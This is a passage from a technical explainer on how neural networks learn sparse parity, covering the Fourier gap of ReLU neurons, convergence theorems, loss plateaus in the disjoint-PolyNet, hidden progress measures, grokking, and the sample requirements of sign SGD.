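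The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether a network trains on a fixed dataset or on new examples at each step. Paren trained on fixed datasets in which 10% to 40% of labels were wrong, well below 49%, and the networks without attention often failed because they fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones. Online training largely avoids this because there is no fixed set of wrong labels to memorize.

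## How the gradient reveals the relevant bits

The gradients on relevant and irrelevant bits differ because a ReLU neuron switches on and off depending on all its inputs together. This switching correlates slightly with many parities, even though no single bit correlates with the label. Barak and colleagues' calculation for a single neuron with equal weights is short enough to give in full.

### The gradient of one neuron

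Suppose n is odd and every weight is 1, so the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ). The loss is the correlation loss, −y·f(x), which falls as the output grows on inputs labelled +1 or shrinks on inputs labelled −1. The hinge loss has the same gradient wherever y·f(x) is below 1.

Increasing the weight on bit i by a small amount changes the sum by that amount times x_i. This changes the output if the sum is positive, and has no effect otherwise. Hence

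gradient on weight i = −average of y · x_i · [sum > 0]

where [sum > 0] is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative.

The label y is the product of the relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, x_i appears twice in y·x_i and cancels, so y·x_i is the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y·x_i is a parity of k + 1 bits. Each entry of the gradient is therefore, up to sign, the correlation between [sum > 0] and a parity of k − 1 bits for a relevant bit or k + 1 bits for an irrelevant one.

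The function [sum > 0] equals ½ + ½·majority, so each gradient entry is minus one half of a Fourier coefficient of the majority vote on n bits. Because reordering the bits doesn't change the majority vote, every parity of a given order has the same coefficient.

At order 1, the coefficient is the probability p that the other n − 1 bits are tied, because only then does a single bit decide the vote. For n = 31, p is about 0.1445. At a higher odd order t, the size of the coefficient is

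p · C((n − 1)/2, (t − 1)/2) / C(n − 1, t − 1)

where C(a, b) means "a choose b". Barak and colleagues take this formula from O'Donnell's textbook. The signs alternate from one odd order to the next. For n = 31, the coefficient is −p/29 at order 3, about −0.0050, and p/261 at order 5, about 0.00055.

| n = 31 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority coefficient for relevant bits (order k − 1) | 0.1445 | −0.0050 |
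| Majority coefficient for irrelevant bits (order k + 1) | −0.0050 | 0.00055 |
| Gradient on each relevant bit | −0.0722 | 0.0025 |
| Gradient on each irrelevant bit | 0.0025 | −0.0003 |
| Difference in size | 0.0697 | 0.0022 |

The relevant bits can be identified by the size of their gradients, whatever the sign. At k = 2, a step of gradient descent raises the two relevant weights 29 times as much as it lowers the others. At k = 4, the relevant weights move nine times as far as the others. They move down here, but they would move up in a neuron whose second-layer weight is negative.

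### The Fourier gap

The difference in the last row of the table is the Fourier gap. In general, a function h of n bits has a Fourier gap of γ at a set S if

|coefficient of h on S⁻| ≥ |coefficient of h on S⁺| + γ

for every set S⁻ made by removing one bit from S and every set S⁺ made by adding one. For a neuron, h is the derivative of its nonlinear function at the current weighted sum, which for the ReLU is [sum > 0].

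The gap γ determines how accurately a learner needs to estimate the gradient. If every estimated entry is within γ/2 of its true value, the k entries with the largest absolute values belong to the k relevant bits, so a learner could find S from a single gradient estimate.

The number of examples needed for this accuracy grows like 1/γ². For n = 31 and k = 2, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees that about 12,000 examples are enough to estimate all 31 entries accurately with 95% probability. At k = 4, the gap is about 31 times smaller, so the bound rises about a thousandfold, to 12 million examples. This matches growth like n^(k−1), which predicts a factor of 31², or 961.

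The gap shrinks because there are so many parities. As in the SQ bound, the squares of majority's correlations with them add up to at most 1. There are 4,495 parities of order 3 on 31 bits, and majority correlates equally with all of them, so each correlation is at most 1/√4,495, or about 0.015. The actual value is a third of that. For even k and n ≥ 4k, Barak and colleagues prove that majority's gap is at least 0.03·(n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2). For fixed k, this shrinks at the same rate as the upper limit, so no other function that treats all bits alike could have a much larger gap.

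Some condition on n is necessary. For the majority of three bits, the coefficients at orders 1 and 3 are equal in size, so a three-input neuron with equal weights has no gap at k = 2.

The gap also explains why networks can learn from very noisy labels. Random label errors shrink every entry of the average gradient by the same factor, so the relevant entries are still the largest.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded size need at least about n^(k−1) online steps to learn the parity if their random starting weights favor no direction. So far, proofs cover only special cases, such as gradient descent on the population gradient with added noise.

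### From finding the bits to computing the parity

A single ReLU neuron can't compute a parity, so after finding the relevant bits, the network still has to combine several neurons that depend on them.

This is possible because a parity depends only on the sum s of its relevant bits. As s goes from −k to k in steps of 2, the label alternates between +1 and −1, so its graph is a zigzag. Each ReLU neuron contributes one bend to the network's output, and its constant, or bias, determines where the bend is. For the hidden pair {1,3}, with s = x₁ + x₃, three neurons do it:

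16·ReLU(s/4) − 12·ReLU(s/4 + ½) + 4·ReLU(s/4 + 1)

This is twice the parity, since it equals 2 when s is 2 or −2, and −2 when s is 0. Shoshani and Shamir state that k + 1 neurons are enough for a parity of order k in a network like this one, which adds no constant to its output. The proof by Barak and colleagues uses only k neurons, which is one too few without such a constant. The error is easy to fix and doesn't affect how the network's requirements grow.

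Their proof that training finds such a combination has two stages. The first is one very large step on the first layer:

1. Each neuron starts with random weights of +1 or −1 and a random bias between −1 and 1. Flipping the sign of a weight doesn't change the size of any Fourier coefficient, so every neuron has the same gap as majority.
2. Neurons come in pairs with opposite second-layer weights, so the network's output is exactly zero at first and the hinge loss has the same gradient as the correlation loss.
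3. Weight decay is set to 1 for this step, which erases the starting weights. What remains is a multiple of the gradient.

With the learning rate in the proof, the relevant weights end up with size 1/(2k), and the irrelevant ones are smaller by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1). At n = 1,001 and k = 4, these sizes are 0.125 and about 0.0004. The 997 irrelevant terms partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.012, so the neuron now depends almost entirely on the four relevant bits.

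If a neuron's relevant weights all started with the same sign, they are also equal after the step, so the neuron computes a function of s. The starting signs match with probability 1/2^(k−1), or one in eight at k = 4. A wide enough network therefore contains such neurons with all the biases needed for the zigzag.

In the second stage, SGD trains only the second-layer weights. The loss is convex in those weights, so it has no suboptimal local minima, and standard theory guarantees that SGD gets close to the best combination.

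### The convergence theorem and its limits

The resulting theorem applies when k is even and n is odd, with n at least on the order of k⁴·log(nk/ε), where ε is the target loss. It requires a network width on the order of 2^k·k·log(k/ε) and batches on the order of n^k·log(n/ε) examples. Under these conditions, the network's expected loss falls to ε or below at some point within a number of steps that, for fixed k, grows only polynomially with n and 1/ε. The required width hardly depends on n, so a small network can learn a parity hidden among very many bits.

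The batches are larger than the n^(k−1) examples needed to find the relevant bits because the proof must also bound the combined effect of the irrelevant weights. There are almost n of these, each with its own random error, so the proof requires a gradient estimate about √n times more accurate, which takes n times as many examples.

The theorem covers a much narrower range of settings than the experiments, where training also succeeded with tiny batches, ordinary starting weights, and both layers trained together throughout.

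Small batches are a problem for the proof because the weights move before the signal is visible. At n = 31 and k = 4, a single example contributes 0, +1 or −1 to each gradient entry, while the signal on a relevant bit is 0.0025. Gradients have to accumulate over thousands of steps before such a signal emerges. If the weights stayed fixed, summing the gradients from many small batches would be equivalent to using one large batch. But each step changes the weights, so the next gradient involves slightly different Fourier coefficients.

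Barak and colleagues suspect that this drift is why learning takes longer at large n than the power law from small inputs predicts. They left the small-batch case open. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) still treat the accumulated gradients as an average at fixed weights. They call this an approximation and motivate it by how slowly the weights change early in training.

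Ordinary starting weights are a problem because they turn the majority vote into a weighted majority, in which some bits count more than others. A proof would need to show that the weighted majority's coefficients of order k − 1 are large enough. Shoshani and Shamir note that such coefficients are well understood only for plain majority or for very small sets. They also prove that with Gaussian weights the coefficients are typically exponentially small in k, which matters for parities of high order.

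Later theorems remove some of the restrictions. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu et al., 2024) covers both odd and even k and requires only about n^(k−1) examples in total. Its method still starts from weights of +1 or −1 and uses batches of about n^(k−1) examples. It also moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction its gradient indicates, unless the gradient is below a threshold. The threshold filters out most of the noise on irrelevant bits. For k = 2, the paper reports a 2023 proof by Glasgow for a ReLU network trained by plain SGD.

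### Measuring the gap in other networks

Where no proof exists, one can compute the gap directly if n is small. Barak and colleagues did this at n = 15 for ReLU neurons with random uniform and Gaussian weights, averaging over all 32,768 inputs. A considerable share of these neurons had a gap comparable to that of the majority function.

This is encouraging for networks with many neurons, which don't need a good gap in every neuron. However, the measurement is less strict than the formal definition. It compares the largest gradient on any relevant bit with the largest on any irrelevant bit, so a positive value guarantees only that at least one relevant bit stands out. Results at n = 15 also don't show how quickly the gap shrinks as n grows.

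A second experiment measured the gap throughout the training of a single neuron that takes the sine of a weighted sum. In the ten runs shown, the gap was positive from the start, though somewhat smaller than the majority function's, and then grew. The convergence theorem doesn't explain this growth, because its proof uses only the gradient at the starting weights.

A simple case suggests why the gap might grow. Suppose training has reduced all 27 irrelevant weights of the ReLU neuron with n = 31 and k = 4 to zero, while the relevant weights are still equal. The gradient on each relevant bit now has size 0.0625, compared with 0.0025 when all 31 weights were equal, and the gradient on the irrelevant bits is zero. So the signal on the relevant bits can become much stronger as the irrelevant weights shrink. The weight drift that complicates the proof may also help training.

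### Odd orders and the shape of the activation

The neuron in the first calculation gets no signal when k is odd and at least 3. The coefficients on relevant and irrelevant bits then have orders k − 1 and k + 1, which are both even, and all of majority's even-order coefficients are zero. This is because flipping every input bit reverses the majority vote but leaves a parity of even order unchanged, so the contributions from each input and its opposite cancel. This also holds for a weighted majority.

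A bias removes this symmetry by moving the threshold away from zero. With n = 31, k = 3 and a bias of −4, the neuron switches on only when the sum is at least 5. The gradient then has size 0.0074 on relevant bits and 0.0007 on irrelevant ones, and the size of this gap falls between those for k = 2 and k = 4. Barak and colleagues found that some of their setups failed for odd k unless they included a bias, either trainable or fixed.

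The nonlinear function, or activation, also affects the signal, because the coefficients come from its derivative. The derivative of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and this jump correlates with parities of both low and high order. The derivative of the squaring function is twice the weighted sum, which correlates only with single bits, so a squaring neuron can reveal the relevant bits at k = 2 but gets no signal at k = 3 or above.

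The k-th power works better because its derivative contains products of at most k − 1 different bits, so the gradient on irrelevant bits is exactly zero. But using it requires knowing k in advance.

Barak and colleagues describe a tradeoff between sharp activations, which give the strongest signal, and smooth ones, which can make the parity easier to represent and cause fewer problems with local minima. Smooth activations can also have a Fourier gap. Singh and colleagues analyzed neurons that apply the smooth tanh function to the shifted and rescaled sum of s input bits. The coefficients on relevant bits shrink like s^(−(k−1)/2), and those on irrelevant bits shrink at least as fast as s^(−(k+1)/2). If the neuron uses all n bits, the signal shrinks with n at the same rate as for majority. For a fixed k, a sharp activation can therefore strengthen the signal but is not essential.

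### Deep networks that have to learn as a whole

In a deeper network, several layers together can find a parity even when the first layer would get no signal alone. Barak and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that use the squaring function in every layer except the last, which is linear. Two squaring layers are enough to build a parity of order 4:

- The first layer can compute (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂, and likewise for x₃ and x₄.
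- After removing the constants and rescaling, the second layer can compute (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The result is the parity apart from a constant and a factor of 2. Each additional squaring layer doubles the highest order the network can represent, so a network with L layers can reach order 2^(L−1).

One way to train such a network is layer by layer. The first layer learns to predict the label as well as it can on its own, then stays fixed while the next one trains. At k = 4 this fails. The product y·x_i is a parity of order 3 or 5, but the derivative of a squaring neuron correlates only with single bits, so the population gradient is zero on every weight, whatever the starting weights are, and more data can't help.

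Training all the layers together adds a factor to the first layer's gradient that measures how strongly the final output depends on each first-layer neuron. With two squaring layers, this factor depends on the outputs of all the first-layer neurons, which contain products of two bits. Multiplying it by the neuron's own derivative gives products of up to three bits. Only the relevant bits receive a signal, because these products can correlate with the parity of order 3 that a relevant bit needs but not with the parity of order 5 that an irrelevant bit needs. The signal for bits 1 and 2 can depend on another neuron that already responds to the product x₃x₄, so the neurons can't learn their parts separately.

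In the experiments, three-layer networks with only two neurons in the first layer and one in the second learned parities of orders 1 to 4 on 10, 20 and 30 bits. All ten runs in each setting succeeded within 20,000 steps. Four-layer networks learned orders up to 6 within 50,000 steps. They needed up to 500,000 steps to learn order 7, and order 8 on 10 bits. As expected, networks failed when the order was too high for them to represent.

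These results are a counterexample to a principle Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proposed in 2019, that training a deep network works only if a shallow one already does reasonably well. They also show a limit of theories that analyze one layer at a time. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025), for example, studies layer-by-layer training on targets built up in stages, but its main assumption excludes the sign of a product of three hidden features, which is closely related to parity. Barak and colleagues tested only small squaring networks and left explaining theoretically why these networks succeed to future work.

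## Why the loss stays flat while the weights make progress

The error stays near 50% for a long time even though the relevant bits receive a consistent signal from the first step of training. Barak and colleagues explain why for a simplified network, the disjoint-PolyNet, whose training can be solved with a short equation. The network's relevant weights speed up each other's growth, so most of that growth comes late, and they have to grow a good deal before the predictions noticeably improve.

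### A network that multiplies

A PolyNet is a network that multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs. In a disjoint-PolyNet, each sum covers a separate block of n/k inputs. Each block has to contain exactly one relevant bit, but this makes the search only a little easier. With four blocks of 100 inputs, there are 100 million possible sets of relevant bits, about a tenth of the 1.05 billion sets of four bits among 400.

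The loss is the correlation loss, −y·f(x). The gradient on a weight is the negative of the average, over all inputs, of the label times the weight's input bit times the sums of the other blocks. A product of bits averages to zero unless every bit cancels with a copy of itself. The label contains one relevant bit from each block. The sums of the other blocks can cancel theirs, but the relevant bit in the weight's own block cancels only if it is the weight's input bit. The population gradient is therefore exactly zero on every irrelevant weight, and its size on a relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights.

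Let v_i be the relevant weight in block i. With very small training steps, gradient descent approaches a smooth process called gradient flow, in which

dv_i/dt = product of v_j over all j ≠ i

If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal to each other, and the equation becomes

dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k of at least 3, the solution is

v = (1 − (k − 2)·t)^(−1/(k−2))

At k = 4 this is v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which starts at 1 and becomes infinite at t = ½. The weight becomes infinite only because the correlation loss keeps falling as the outputs grow. With the hinge loss, growth would stop once the outputs were large enough.

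The larger a relevant weight v is, the faster it grows. At k = 4, its growth rate is 1 when v = 1, 8 when v = 2, and 1,000 when v = 10. Halfway through training, v has risen only to 1.41.

### When the error starts to fall

With k = 4 and blocks of 100 inputs, each block's sum contains one relevant term, +v or −v, and 99 irrelevant terms of +1 or −1, whose weights have not moved. The irrelevant terms partly cancel and typically add up to about √99, or 9.95, in one direction or the other. The block's sum has the same sign as its relevant term unless the irrelevant terms outweigh it in the opposite direction. The prediction is wrong when an odd number of the four blocks have the wrong sign, which gives

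error = ½ − ½·a⁴

where a is the probability that the irrelevant terms of a block add up to less than v in size.

The error reaches 49% when a⁴ is 0.02, so a must be about 0.376. Under a bell-curve approximation of the irrelevant sum, this happens when v is 0.49 times 9.95, or about 4.9. Reaching a given v takes a fraction 1 − 1/v² of the total time, so reaching 4.9 takes about 96% of it.

| Relevant weight v | Share of total time elapsed | a | Error |
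|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.16 | 49.97% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 0.31 | 49.5% |
| 6 | 97.2% | 0.45 | 47.9% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.69 | 39.0% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 0.96 | 8.3% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.5% |

After three quarters of the time, the relevant weights have doubled, but the error is only 0.03 percentage points below 50%. On 8,192 test examples, chance alone typically moves the measured error by about half a percentage point, so nobody would notice the improvement.

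The fourth power in the formula keeps the error flat while a is small, but the acceleration of v accounts for most of the plateau. If v instead rose from 1 to 30 at a constant rate over the same period, the error would fall below 49% after only 13% of that period.

The measured loss also looks flat, even though its true average is falling. The average correlation loss is −v⁴, so it falls from −1 to −16 as v doubles. But a typical output is about 10,000 in size, the product of four sums of about 10, and early in training its sign is almost unrelated to the label. An average over 8,192 examples therefore varies by about 110 by chance, which hides a fall of 15. The fall reaches twice the chance variation only when v is slightly above 4, after about 94% of the time.

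### The plateau theorem

Barak and colleagues prove a general version for k of at least 3 and starting weights drawn from a bell curve. Let n′ = n/k be the number of inputs per block, and suppose that the product of the relevant starting weights is positive. Then, with high probability, the error stays above 49% for all but a small share of the total time. Apart from logarithmic factors, that share is at most on the order of

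(n′)^(1−k/2)

At k = 4 this is proportional to 1/n′, so blocks ten times as long leave a tenth as much time for the visible drop. At k = 3 it shrinks only as 1/√n′. If all weights start at 1, the plateau at k = 3 takes about 71% of the time with blocks of 100 inputs and 97% with blocks of 10,000. For any fixed error threshold below 50%, not just 49%, the plateau takes up nearly all of the time once the blocks are long enough.

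The theorem doesn't cover k = 2, where dv/dt = v and growth is only exponential. With two blocks of 100 inputs, the error falls below 49% after about 18% of the time it takes to reach 1%. At k = 4, that fraction is 96%.

The relevant weights don't have to start equal. The equations imply that their squares all grow by the same amount, so the small ones catch up. If an odd number of the relevant weights are negative, their product is negative, and they all shrink in magnitude until the smallest one crosses zero, after which they start to grow. This happens in half of all starts, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

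A second theorem covers SGD with any batch size, including one. It assumes starting weights of +1 or −1, again with a positive product, and a learning rate that adapts to the size of the weights. The network reaches an error of ε within roughly (n′)^(2k−1)·log(1/ε) steps. The proof uses steps so small that random movement shifts each weight by at most ½, while the consistent push on the relevant weights adds up. The theorem covers the small batches that the proof for ReLU networks could not handle, but its exponent is nearly twice the k of the SQ bound.

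Ordinary networks don't multiply blocks of inputs, so the equation for v does not describe them exactly. They can have similar feedback, though, because the gradient on a ReLU neuron's relevant weights can grow as its irrelevant weights shrink.

### What counts as a progress measure

The error is a poor guide to progress during the plateau, so an experimenter needs another way to track training. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any number computed from the current state of training that is statistically dependent on the time left until the network has learned the task. Knowing the number must therefore help predict the remaining time. For plain SGD the state is just the weights, while for optimizers such as Adam it also includes running averages of past gradients.

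In the disjoint-PolyNet with equal starting weights, v is a perfect progress measure because the remaining time is exactly 1/((k − 2)·v^(k−2)). At k = 4, a network with v = 2 always has a quarter of its total time left.

Barak and colleagues examine three measures for networks in general:

| Measure | Requires knowing S? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the relevant weights | Yes | Gives one number per relevant weight, not a single score |
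| Fourier gap | Yes | An exact value requires averaging over all 2^n inputs |
| Largest weight movement since the start | No | Shows that some weight has moved far, but not why |

The relevant weights are the most direct evidence of hidden progress. Barak and colleagues plotted them for a single sine neuron and for a ReLU network with 10 neurons. The loss began to fall visibly only after the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

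The Fourier gap measures how strongly the gradient currently favors the relevant bits, not how much the network has already learned. It can therefore be positive before training begins, as in the sine neuron, and only its later growth tracks progress.

The largest weight movement is the largest distance between any weight's current and starting values. Computing it requires only a saved copy of the starting weights. If the gradient stayed roughly constant, each weight would follow a random walk, and the weights on the relevant bits would also drift steadily. After t steps, the drift is proportional to t, while the random movement grows only like √t, so the drift eventually dominates.

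For the ReLU neuron with n = 31 and k = 4, the drift overtakes the typical random movement of one weight after about 80,000 examples, or 2,500 steps with batches of 32. The drift needs several times as many examples to stand out from the largest of 31 random movements. Barak and colleagues found that the measured curve clearly differed from the maximum of unbiased random walks while the loss appeared flat.

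### The objection that a step counter also qualifies

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very permissive. For example, suppose a program checks a fixed list of all candidate sets in order and stops at the correct one. The number of steps taken so far is a progress measure, because a program near the end of its list must finish soon. But those steps only rule out wrong candidates for S and build no part of the solution. A step count also helps predict how much longer an ordinary network will take to learn, because learning times cluster around a typical value.

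The only learners without a progress measure are memoryless ones, such as a random search that tests a new set at every step and doesn't record its failures. Its expected remaining time is the same after a million steps as at the start. The existence of a progress measure therefore rules out this kind of search, but it does not show that the Fourier gap guides learning. Barak and colleagues draw the same conclusion and base their argument for the Fourier gap on their theory.

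*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter description, in which a hidden progress measure comes before the sudden change, varies more smoothly, and is causally linked to it. A step counter has no causal link to the change, but the relevant weights do, because the network cannot compute the parity without them.

Another way to exclude trivial measures is to test whether the network's internal features can already support better predictions. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, tested this in two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only a few directions in the input space. At various points in training, Kumar fitted a new second layer to the current first layer, without using the new layer in training.

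In one experiment, the error of the refitted predictor fell from 0.829 to 0.455 within the first 200 of 20,000 updates, while the network's own loss remained near 1. The first layer had therefore already learned much of what it needed, but the trained second layer was not yet using it. This test requires labels but no knowledge of the relevant directions. Kumar also measured how well the network's features aligned with those directions, which does require knowing them. Alignment rose from 0.028 to 0.986 over the same updates.

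Kumar proves that ReLU networks behave this way for a family of targets that doesn't include the one in this experiment. The proof assumes exact population gradients and starting weights that may have to be extremely small. Small weights also keep the loss flat, because an output close to zero hardly affects the loss whichever way the weights point. So the theorem supports the general idea of hidden progress, but it doesn't explain every plateau on sparse parity.

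### Networks and metrics without a plateau

Wide networks that use the k-th power as their activation function are the exception to the plateau. Barak and colleagues studied them more closely by training them on 50 bits with k = 3 at various widths and batch sizes. When width and batch size were both large, the error fell continuously from the start, and increasing either made it fall faster. ReLU networks still had plateaus at every batch size. Barak and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future work.

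This is consistent with the rule that a nearly right set of bits predicts the label no better than a wrong one, because a network's output can be a mixture of parities in which the correct one gradually gains weight. For example, a correlation of 0.2 with the label could bring the error down to 40%. The task makes a plateau likely, but whether one occurs also depends on the network.

The choice of metric can also create a sudden change. In the simplest case, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a score rises smoothly but a test reports only whether it has passed a threshold, so the test result jumps when the score crosses it. Accuracy has such a threshold for each example because the prediction depends only on the sign of the output.

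*Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) measured a milder version of this effect in Transformers that produce 12 output bits. The strictest score, block accuracy, counts an answer as correct only if all 12 bits are right. If errors in different positions were independent, 90% accuracy on each bit would give a block accuracy of only 28%, and 80% block accuracy would require more than 98% per bit. Measured block accuracy near the 80% mark was higher than this calculation predicts, so the errors were not independent. Per-bit and block accuracy had both been rising well before block accuracy reached 80%. An experimenter who recorded only the point at which it passed 80% would have missed this earlier rise, although it was visible in the outputs without studying the weights.

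### Measures built from the finished solution

For tasks other than sparse parity, researchers usually have to find out how the trained network works before they know what to measure. Nanda and colleagues did this for small Transformers that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The networks trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers and fit these long before they could add other pairs, a delay that researchers call grokking.

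The finished network converts each number into sine and cosine waves, then combines them with trigonometric identities so that the waves reinforce each other at the correct answer. The main network in the study used only five frequencies. Removing any one of them made its predictions worse, while removing all the others improved them. Nanda and colleagues turned these tests into two progress measures:

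- Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the output and measures the resulting loss. It shows how well the trigonometric method works without the rest of the network's output.
- Excluded loss removes only the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training examples. It rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric method instead of memorized answers.

The network memorized its training set in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the data). From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

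The plateau here has a different cause than in the disjoint-PolyNet. Memorized answers hid a method that the network had already largely learned, whereas online training on sparse parity has no repeated examples to memorize. In both cases, the useful part of the network grew before the test loss changed.

However, researchers can compute these measures only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes this as typical. Researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to saved copies of the network from earlier in training. This can explain a past transition, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use it to predict when one would happen.

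### Can a measure predict the drop?

Several studies from 2026 look for measures of progress that don't require a full analysis of the finished network. *Two Speeds of Learning* reports general measures that reveal hidden progress on parity, modular addition and related tasks, though they are harder to interpret than measures designed for one task. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tracks a property of the loss surface called the commutator defect. In the runs shown for two language-like tasks, the defect rose before test accuracy did at every learning rate tried (five for one task and six for the other).

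Other candidate measures give little or no warning. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the overall size of the weights usually changes during or after the transition. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapted existing measures to a task close to sparse parity, in which a network decides whether two integers have the same parity. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. Weight movement leveled off early in training, so it was not useful for predicting when the network would generalize.

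A warning signal also needs to be tested on runs that never generalize. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) points out that how early the warning comes depends on the alarm threshold, so the lead time means little without the false alarm rate. Its own test is small, with 5 runs that generalized late and 12 that never did.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran a more demanding test on small language models. The test concerned induction, the ability to use an earlier occurrence of a sequence to predict how a repetition will continue. Induction depends on a simpler component that passes on information about the preceding token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when this component appeared in each. A forecast based only on the step count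 would be the same for all 30 models, so it could not pass the test.

The component's appearance predicted the order in which the models acquired induction almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). It gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. A threshold on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was nearly underway. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without adjusting it, to new models in two altered settings. The forecast interval contained the actual time in 10 of 10 runs in one setting and 9 of 10 in the other.

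Howe also designed a language in which information about the preceding token was useful in itself and trained ten models that could not learn induction. The component appeared in all ten, so the simple rule produced ten false alarms. It produced none when it also required an early improvement in behavior. A necessary part of a solution can grow for reasons unrelated to that solution, and weights may also move for unrelated reasons.

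Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to induction, and nobody has explained exactly why. The disjoint-PolyNet has a similar regularity because, with small steps, changing the learning rate only speeds up or slows down training. At k = 4, the relevant weights therefore always double after 75% of the time needed to learn the parity. Howe's method still covers only one ability in small models, and it requires knowing in advance which component to watch.

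## How much data and time provable methods need

A convergence theorem gives a number of examples and training steps that are enough to learn the parity, which puts an upper limit on how long a plateau can last. Barak and colleagues proved two such theorems, one for ReLU networks and one for the disjoint-PolyNet. Later proofs need far fewer examples, but most of them change the network or the training method. Kou and colleagues used sign SGD, a variant of SGD. In *Feature Learning via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2023), Suzuki, Wu and colleagues studied extremely wide networks with random noise added to every step. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Glasgow analyzed training close to ordinary practice, but only for k = 2.

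The table shows how each requirement grows with n for a fixed k. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target error.

| Guarantee | Width r | Examples | Steps T | Main departures from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, ReLU network | 2^k | n^(k+1) | n | Even k, starting weights of ±1, one huge step on the first layer, then only the second layer trains |
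| Barak and colleagues, disjoint-PolyNet | k weighted sums | (n/k)^(2k−1) | (n/k)^(2k−1) | The network multiplies its sums, and each block of inputs must contain one relevant bit |
| Kou and colleagues | exponential in k | n^(k−1) | log n | k-th power activation, sign steps with a threshold, starting weights of ±1 |
| Suzuki and colleagues | e^n | n | e^n | Added noise, unrealistic width |
| Glasgow, k = 2 only | power of log n | n | power of log n | Small starting weights, batches of at least n examples |

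The disjoint-PolyNet row assumes a batch size of one, so that examples and steps are equal.

For n = 50 and k = 4, n^(k+1) is about 310 million examples and n^(k−1) is 125,000. The information limit is about 18 examples, because there are 230,300 candidate sets. Suzuki and colleagues' method comes closest to that limit, with 50 examples, but it needs e^50 neurons, or about 5 × 10^21. Checking all 230,300 sets would take far less computation. The disjoint-PolyNet bound is also much larger than the number of candidates. For 48 bits in four blocks of 12, the bound is 12^7, or about 36 million steps, and there are 20,736 possible sets.

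These figures compare rates of growth. At n = 50, neither Barak and colleagues' ReLU theorem nor Kou and colleagues' theorem guarantees anything. The ReLU theorem requires n to be at least on the order of k⁴ times a logarithm, and k⁴ alone is 256. Kou and colleagues' theorem has an unspecified constant, but even if it were 1, n would have to be at least about 105 for a 10% error and a 10% chance of failure. At n = 50, the omitted logarithmic factors would raise the batch size from 125,000 to more than a trillion.

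### How sign SGD saves examples

In Kou and colleagues' network, each neuron raises a weighted sum of the inputs to the k-th power. The first-layer weights start at +1 or −1, and the second-layer weights are fixed at +1 or −1. With this activation, the population gradient is zero for weights on irrelevant bits. For a weight on a relevant bit, the gradient's size is k! times the product of the neuron's weights on the other relevant bits. When k = 4, this size is 24 at the start of training.

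At n = 50 and k = 4, one example typically adds about 5,400 of noise to a gradient entry, more than 200 times the signal. Averaging over B examples divides the noise by √B, so bringing it down to the size of the signal takes about 50,000 examples. The noise from one example grows like n^((k−1)/2), so the batch size has to grow like n^(k−1).

Each step then updates every first-layer weight by the same rule:

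new weight = (1 − η) · old weight + η · s

Here s is 0 if the size of the gradient entry is below 0.1·k!, and otherwise +1 or −1, whichever reduces the loss. The factor (1 − η) applies weight decay.

Using only the sign of the gradient keeps the neurons learning at the same rate. With the k-th power, the gradient on one relevant weight depends on the product of the others, so a neuron with slightly larger weights would otherwise learn faster, as in the disjoint-PolyNet. The gradient entries for irrelevant bits contain only noise. Once the batch is large enough to keep that noise below the threshold, s is exactly 0 for these bits, and weight decay shrinks their weights at every step. With η = 0.1, these weights fall from 1 to about 0.00003 in 100 steps.

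The neuron's starting signs determine what happens to its relevant weights. In half of the neurons, on average, the second-layer weight has the same sign as the product of the relevant starting weights. For these neurons, s always matches the sign of each relevant weight, so a weight of 1 stays at (1 − η) + η = 1. In the other half, s opposes the relevant weights, which shrink even faster than the irrelevant ones. Training therefore preserves the useful weights, which are present from the start, while all the others fade within about log n steps.

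The remaining neurons add up to the parity without any further training. For k = 2, one neuron for each of the four sign patterns gives

(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

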